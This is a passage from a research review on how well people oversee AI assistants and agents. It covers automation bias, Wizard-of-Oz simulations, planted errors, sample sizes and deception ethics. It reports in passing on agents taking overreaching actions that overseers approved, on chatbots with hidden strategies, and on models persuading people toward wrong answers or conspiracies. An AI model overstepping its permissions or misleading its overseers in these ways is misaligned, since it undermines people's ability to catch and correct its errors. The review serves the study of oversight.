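Accuracy did not fall when the model was wrong, so the result does not show that its suggestions misled people overall. Someone who answered all 122 questions in the test would get about 12 more right, roughly eight where the model was right and four where it was wrong. More disappointingly, the people added very little. The model alone was right 37.7% of the time, only 0.6 points less than the people who had its help. These were online participants without specialist knowledge, and experts might have added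 more.

### Where the simulations were right

Several results from simulated assistants have close counterparts in the newer studies:

| Pattern | Earlier result | Result from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People catch less as a session goes on | In a flight simulation, people with several tasks were less likely to catch a failure in the last ten minutes than in the first ten | Testers refused 17% of dangerous commands early on and 5% after 50 requests |
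| Overseers add little to the machine's performance | Skitka's aid was right on 88 of 100 events, and people using it on 88.67 | GPT-5-mini was right on 37.7% of its least certain questions, and people using it on 38.3% |
| Skill helps but does not solve the problem | With wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time and very experienced ones 46% | Beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57% |
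| Warnings are not enough | 28% of Volvo drivers who had to avoid an obstacle crashed, although they had read or heard about the car's limits | Programmers left 61% of silent defects unfixed, although they knew the check was incomplete |

The similarities are striking because the tasks have so little in common, but their causes may differ. Testers may have refused fewer commands late in a session because they trusted the agent more, or because they were tired or wanted to finish.

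The same uncertainty affects the finding that people check less as a machine proves reliable. Users of agents say they do this, and checking declined after one correct programming task. But the flight-simulator experiments gave some people a more reliable machine than others, and none of the 2026 experiments did this with agents. The evidence from agents is therefore consistent with the older result but is a weaker test of it.

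People still take fluent answers for accurate ones. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users treated ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. In the experiment with the invented model Theta, explanations were also persuasive, but links to sources reduced over-reliance.

Samir Passi is an author of Mitchell's paper, the interview study of developers and the laboratory report, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected teams would be.

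### What the simulations left out

Participants in most simulations could not decide how much to supervise. The experimenters chose the task, the assistant and when participants had to respond. Claude Code users, by contrast, could turn off requests for approval, and developers could limit what an agent could access or let it run freely on a prototype. A study that begins when an answer appears on the screen misses these decisions, which may affect the outcome more than the final check of the answer does.

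Most simulations also gave each person a single assistant. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that one person cannot review every decision by a fleet of agents, so the problem becomes choosing which agents to look at. Someone supervising ten agents that each ask for approval every two minutes has at most 12 seconds per request. When Yan's participants decided on every action, with descriptions in plain language, they took about eight seconds per decision and still approved 40% of the overreaching actions.

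Agents could ask for help when they are unsure, but that helps only if they are less confident when they are wrong. Xu and colleagues found that on questions about detecting deception, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. An overseer who used such confidence scores to choose which answers to check would do no better than picking them at random, however carefully she checked each one.

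Long tasks create another difficulty because an agent builds on its earlier steps. A mistake in the first few minutes can spoil hours of work that otherwise looks sound, whereas in most experiments, accepting one wrong answer has no effect on the next question. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent "starts doing random things". Others found it easier to stop the agent and start again than to correct it halfway, so a mistake found late wastes more work.

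The simulations were also too short to show how supervising AI affects the overseer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI erodes the skills and attention people need to supervise it, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their own coding skills were "getting rusty". Researchers could measure this by planting comparable errors in the same developers' work several months apart, and doing the same with a group that keeps writing its own code.

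## What the studies share and what threatens their validity

The main simulations differ in almost everything that could affect how carefully people check an assistant's work:

| Study | Who or what produced the behaviour | Hidden or declared | Wrong outputs | Stakes | Duration | Measure | Later test with a real system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listening typewriter, 1983 | Typist | Hidden | Not varied | Ordinary letters | Several letters | Speed, opinions | Yes, dictation software |
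| Flight simulation with an aid, 1999 | Script | No person involved | 12 of 100 events | Low | About 67 minutes | Missed events, false instructions followed | Similar pattern with AI agents |
| Guide robot, 2016 | Researcher | Hidden | One blunder, for half the main group | Staged fire | One visit | Whether people followed | No |
| Supervised car, 2018 | Software and a test leader | Partly hidden | One or two failures | Staged obstacle | 30 minutes | Crashes | No direct test |
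| Travel assistant, 2020 | Customer-support professionals | Hidden | None planted | Imaginary trip | 15 to 20 minutes | Ratings | No |
| Programming assistant, 2021 | Programmers | Hidden | None planted | Paid test work | 90 minutes | Dialogues, tasks completed | No direct test |
| Chest X-ray advice, 2021 | Human experts | Hidden behind an AI label for some | 2 of 8 cases | No patient at risk | 10 to 15 minutes | Diagnostic accuracy | Partly, with ChatGPT's advice |
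| Data-analysis assistant, 2023 | Researcher using ChatGPT | Hidden | None planted | Test analysis | 75 minutes | Suggestions used | No direct test |
| Student debates, 2023 | Students and researchers | Declared | One of the two debaters | A score | 2.7 rounds on average | Judges' accuracy | Yes, GPT-4 Turbo |
| Family assistant, 2026 | Researchers editing a model's replies | Hidden | Not counted | Real family plans | Four weeks | Chats, interviews | No |

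The travel, programming, data-analysis and family assistants could respond to almost anything, but researchers planted no errors in their responses. Researchers who controlled the errors mostly used a script or fixed advice. Few experiments have therefore used a hidden person's main advantage, the ability to respond flexibly, and also counted the mistakes that participants let through.

### What held up, and what differed

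In studies that counted wrong outputs, people accepted many of them. Skitka's students followed 65% of the false instructions, radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses, and debate judges sided with 40% of dishonest consultants. The causes differed, so a reminder to look at the evidence might have helped only the students. They probably did not look at the gauges, whereas the Volvo drivers watched the obstacle and waited for the car to act, and the judges had no access to the story.

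Several of the older experiments suggested that people check less after an assistant has performed well. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that this depends on whether people learn when it was right. In one of their experiments, 203 students discussed five two-choice questions about science, logic and probability with a language model. It argued for the right answer to all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer to all four. On the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the student had earlier given correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The table gives the share who switched to the wrong answer:

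| | Model right on the first four | Model wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

When people received feedback, a perfect record made them much more likely to accept the next mistake, as the half-hour of faultless driving may have done in the Volvo experiments. Four wrong answers in a row did not make people more careful if they received no feedback. In an earlier experiment without feedback, participants rated the always-wrong model as mistaken more often than the always-right one, but they still followed it about as often on the last question (89% compared with 90%).

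Some overseers seem to do much better. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that quiz teams with help from real AI systems switched from a right answer to a wrong one on only 1.7% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Those questions include ones on which the AI agreed with the teams. If the AI was wrong on a tenth of those questions, the teams followed 17% of its wrong answers, which would still be low compared with the other studies.

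### Whether participants believe the cover story

Estimates of how many people suspect a hidden human vary widely. In *Vero*, Schecter, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023) simulated an AI teammate on Zoom, using a person who spoke in an ordinary voice behind an animated image. An introductory video included a clip of Google's phone-calling software to persuade participants that a machine could talk so naturally. Only 8.33% of the 168 participants thought they had worked with a human.

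In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), 179 people each had 12 customer-service chats with a hidden student. Afterwards, 5% were certain that they had been talking to a human, another 21% strongly suspected it and 30% had a slight suspicion. The share who saw through the deception is therefore 5%, 26% or 56%, depending on whether strong or slight suspicion counts. Some participants also had an unusual advantage, because the students had recruited them from their own social circles and a few students let the secret slip.

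Asking participants whether they suspected a hidden human can produce misleading answers. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 150 of 509 people in the control group (29.5%) reported seeing an AI label they had not been shown. A direct question about a hidden human may likewise create some of the suspicion it is meant to measure. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes interviews that revealed a chatbot's hidden strategies in stages, so researchers could record what participants believed before they learned the truth. In a hidden-human study, an interviewer could first ask participants how they thought the assistant worked, then whether anything seemed odd, and finally whether a person might have been involved.

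Researchers often exclude participants who suspect that the AI is a human, as *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* did. This can bias a study of oversight, because people who notice the hidden human's typing errors may also be good at noticing planted errors. Suppose that 10 of 100 participants suspect a human and catch 80% of the planted errors, while the other 90 catch 40%. Excluding the 10 lowers the catch rate from 44% to 40%. Researchers should report the result with and without the suspicious participants.

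*Has Wizard of Oz Testing Passed Its Use By Date?* (2023) proposes a stricter check. Researchers tell participants that they will deal with a human in one part of the study and an AI in the other, without saying which comes first. The same wizard plays both, and participants rate how autonomous each one seemed. If the ratings are the same, participants could not tell the supposed AI from the human. But the announcement alerts participants that they may be dealing with a human, so the check belongs in a pilot study.

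Capable chatbots have probably made the cover story easier to believe. The customer-service study took place before the release of ChatGPT, and participants gave humour, empathy and emojis as reasons for suspecting a human. Chatbots now use all three. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues described the adviser only as "an advisor", and 53% of participants with a human adviser judged it to be an AI. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, never mentioned AI to participants in group chats, who still took human teammates for AI in 27.6% of their judgements. None of these studies tested the same cover story before and after ChatGPT, so the size of the change is unknown.

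Writing like an AI has also become harder for people. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, 94% of participants advised by the real model recognised it as an AI. The model and the human advisers both sent messages roughly every 30 seconds, but the model's were four times as long.

Disbelief may matter less for reliance than for ratings, as the chest X-ray experiment also suggested. People with a human adviser were about equally likely to follow the advice whether they thought it came from an AI (51%) or a person (47%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

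### What the wizard adds

*Wizard of Oz Studies in HRI* (Riek, 2012) reviewed 54 experiments on human-robot interaction from 2001 to 2011. In 90.7% of them, researchers limited what the wizard could make the robot say or do, but in only 11% did they limit what the wizard could perceive. A wizard with ten prepared sentences can still hear that a participant is annoyed and choose the best sentence in response, but the future robot might not be able to detect the annoyance. Only 3.7% of the experiments reported measuring the wizard's errors, and 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand.

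Riek proposed guidelines under which researchers should report how many wizards took part, who they were, how much training they had and whether they knew the hypothesis. Researchers should also report what the wizards could perceive and produce, how they controlled for accidental and deliberate errors, and whether the simulation convinced participants. Reporting these details lets readers judge how much a flaw matters, though it does not remove the flaw.

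Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-Tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms*, followed the guidelines in a study of a robotic arm that people direct by looking at objects. The wizard was an experimenter who knew the study's purpose but could do little to influence the results, because the arm's movements were programmed in advance. If the wizard made a mistake, the team repeated the trial. Repeating trials works well for testing a control system, but in a study of oversight the participant would already have seen the arm fail and might watch it more closely afterwards.

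Differences between wizards are a bigger problem when they write their own replies. Schecter and colleagues used 23 wizards and checked their consistency by comparing the average length of what they said. They found no significant differences, but they had only about two observations per wizard in each condition, so the check could have missed large ones. Replies of the same length can also differ in accuracy. A better check would be to have independent raters score a sample of replies for accuracy and confidence.

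Prepared recordings, like those in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, remove most of this variation, but then the assistant cannot answer questions. If wizards must improvise, researchers can at least give each wizard the same number of participants from every group, so that a very persuasive wizard affects all groups equally.

Fatigue is harder to separate from the effects under study. In the customer-service study, the wizard chatted with each participant for about an hour and a half. If the wizard becomes slower and less careful during a session, participants may trust the assistant less, and researchers could mistake that drop in trust for a response to the assistant's earlier errors. Researchers can detect the problem by checking logs of the wizard's reply times and typing errors. They can also vary the order of tasks between participants so that fatigue doesn't always affect the same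 task.

A wizard who knows the hypothesis may unintentionally bias the results in its favor. Researchers can prevent this by not telling the wizard which group each participant is in, as in the travel-assistant study. The transparency study kept the same information from its chatbot by never sending the participant's group to the chatbot's server. A wizard who plants errors usually has to know which replies are wrong, but not which participants were warned about them.

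### Delays and unconvincing mistakes

Slow replies sometimes give a wizard away. Participants in the customer-service study often cited delays as a sign of a human, but some of those who met Vero cited them as a sign of a machine. The researchers whom Schlögl and colleagues interviewed blamed delays on wizards who had too much to monitor or too little training. Rehearsal can reduce both problems.

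Delays could also affect oversight even when participants don't suspect that a human is answering. People usually take longer over difficult questions, so the hidden human's slowest replies are probably the most likely to be wrong. An overseer could learn to check after every long pause, and would then look more skilled than she would with an assistant whose pauses didn't signal likely errors. Researchers can remove this clue by sending every reply after the same interval, but the interval must be long enough for the hardest question.

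The mistakes themselves may be easier to catch when a human makes them. In the experiment that compared human advisers with GPT-5, Jones and colleagues told both to argue for whichever answer they had been assigned. On the final question, they persuaded people this often:

| Adviser | When arguing for the right answer | When arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% |

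Human stand-ins would have produced only about half of the model's effect, as in the quiz experiment with Claude. This was partly because the human advisers argued badly for answers they did not believe. They succeeded 26% of the time with a wrong answer they had rejected themselves, and 43% of the time with one they had chosen. The evidence for this pattern on the final question was borderline (*p* = 0.051).

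A planted error may therefore be less convincing than an honest mistake by the same wizard. Researchers could avoid this by collecting a language model's real mistakes, along with the explanations it gave, and having the wizard send those. But nobody can yet collect the mistakes of future assistants.

### Short sessions with little at stake

Of the studies in the table whose length is known, all but one lasted 90 minutes or less. This can be long enough for people to learn whom to trust. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, which gave feedback, the always-wrong model's success rate fell from 56% on the first question to 35% on the fourth. But an hour is too short to show whether people eventually start checking mechanically.

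None of the studies in the table varied the stakes while keeping the task the same, so even the direction of the bias is uncertain. People with more to lose might check more carefully, or they might defer to the assistant because they fear making a mistake on their own. Paying participants for correct decisions helps, but a small payment cannot reproduce the fear of harming a patient. The drills proposed in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* come closer to real stakes because they take place during people's ordinary work.

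Participants may also do what they think the experimenter wants, as those who followed the guide robot may have done. Instructions can also make participants more skeptical. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, which is more warning than most people get before they use a chatbot. To measure this influence, researchers could tell half the participants that the study is about how useful the assistant is and the other half that it is about catching mistakes. A large difference in over-reliance between the groups would mean that the result depends heavily on what people think the study is for.

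### When errors are rare

An experiment on a good assistant needs a great many decisions, because only the wrong outputs provide information about over-reliance. If people accept a share *p* of wrong outputs, the number needed to estimate *p* to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, is

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*) × (1.96 / 0.10)²

The number of wrong outputs needed is largest when *p* is 50%, at 0.25 × 384 = 96. An assistant that errs 2% of the time produces 96 wrong outputs in 4,800 decisions, which take 40 hours of participants' time at 30 seconds each. With an assistant that errs 20% of the time, the experiment needs only 480 decisions, or four hours.

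The real saving is smaller, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Twenty decisions by a careless overseer provide less information than one decision each by 20 people. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of wrong outputs each person sees and *r* measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose that *r* is 0.2 and each person makes 100 decisions:

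| Error rate | Wrong outputs per person | Wrong outputs needed | People needed | Total decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | about 115 | 58 | 5,800 |
| 20% | 20 | about 461 | about 23 | about 2,300 |

Planting ten times as many errors now reduces the work by a factor of only two and a half.

The required sample grows again if researchers count only cases in which the assistant changed someone's mind. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance cannot be inferred when the person had already given the same answer as the AI. If that happens with half of the wrong outputs, the simple calculation requires 192 wrong outputs instead of 96, or 9,600 decisions at a 2% error rate.

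A higher error rate makes the experiment affordable but may also make people more careful. The clearest evidence comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an image of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and others in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, the same effect occurs in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target.

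If overseers behave similarly, a study with a 20% error rate will underestimate the share of mistakes they miss at 2%. The effect could be even larger in supervision, because an overseer can approve an answer without reading it, whereas someone screening bags has to look at every image. But the experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that frequent errors change people's behaviour much less if nobody tells them about the errors. Researchers could therefore withhold feedback until the end, provided that the real task would not supply any. Programming does supply feedback, because programmers can see their code crash whatever the experimenter does.

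The Volvo experiments dealt with the problem differently, by giving people half an hour of nearly faultless driving before the critical failure. This preserves the effect of a good record but yields only one important observation per person. Of the 76 drivers, 21 crashed, so the 28% crash rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Online studies could use the same design with a long run of correct answers and several hundred participants, who are much easier to recruit than drivers for a test track.

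Researchers can also have different groups work with error rates of, say, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. If over-reliance rises steadily as errors become rarer, they can estimate how high it would be at 2%. The estimate depends on the trend continuing, so a smaller group should also work at 2% as a check.

Methods for helping people find rare targets have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and others tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials, which are similar to planted errors, did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. For an organisation that can afford a second reviewer, planted errors may therefore not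 work as well.

### The ethics of deception

People cannot give fully informed consent to a study that the researchers have misdescribed. Researchers usually tell them the truth afterwards and let them withdraw. In the customer-service study, the researchers first told participants by letter that they would chat with autonomous agents. In a second letter, they revealed that humans had operated the agents and that they were interested in participants' emotions. Participants then had seven days to remove their data. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (2026), participants could also meet the person who had controlled the robot.

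Researchers can be more open at the start. Jones and colleagues wrote in their consent form that the study required some deception, without explaining what it was. In their first experiment, the model still persuaded 79% of people on the last question. Every participant received the notice, so the experiment can't rule out that it may have made people somewhat more suspicious, but over-reliance could still be observed.

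Debriefing also has to correct any false beliefs participants have picked up. A person who finds out that the assistant was a human may still believe the false medical advice it gave. Jones and colleagues gave participants the correct answers to every question. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a more thorough method, in which participants misled by a model had a second conversation that corrected each false claim.

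People may tell a machine things that they would not want a stranger to read. When a hidden human plays the machine, debriefing cannot undo this privacy problem, because the human has already read everything by then. The customer-service researchers gave participants a fictional identity and repeatedly asked them not to share personal information, but some gave details that may have been their own.

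The wizards may need protection too. Some of the people who played Vero reported insults and sarcasm from participants who thought they were talking to software. *Wizard of Awwws* examines the psychological impact of such studies on the researchers, which ethics review generally overlooks because it focuses on participants.

Deception can also spoil later studies. Someone who has learned that one "AI" was a student may doubt the next one, or warn a friend who is about to take part. Vero's wizards attended the university where the researchers recruited participants, so they deleted Vero's name and pictures from their accounts after each session. None of the studies described here followed participants into a later experiment to measure their distrust. Laboratories that share a pool of participants could ask people whether an earlier study deceived them, and compare the suspicion of those who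 say yes with that of newcomers.

Some deception is easy to avoid. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), researchers told participants that human-written explanations came from an AI, so that opinions about humans and machines would not affect the ratings. They could have kept the stated source just as constant by attributing every explanation to "the adviser", much as Jones and colleagues did. If a language model plays the assistant, as in *On LLM Wizards*, researchers can truthfully tell participants that they are talking to an AI.

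Telling participants that a human is playing the AI avoids deceiving them, and the wizard no longer has to worry about typing errors or pauses. Deception is easiest to defend when the study is about participants' belief, such as whether families become attached to an AI. It is harder to defend when the study tests whether a lawyer can find a planted error in a contract, because the error is equally wrong whoever wrote it.
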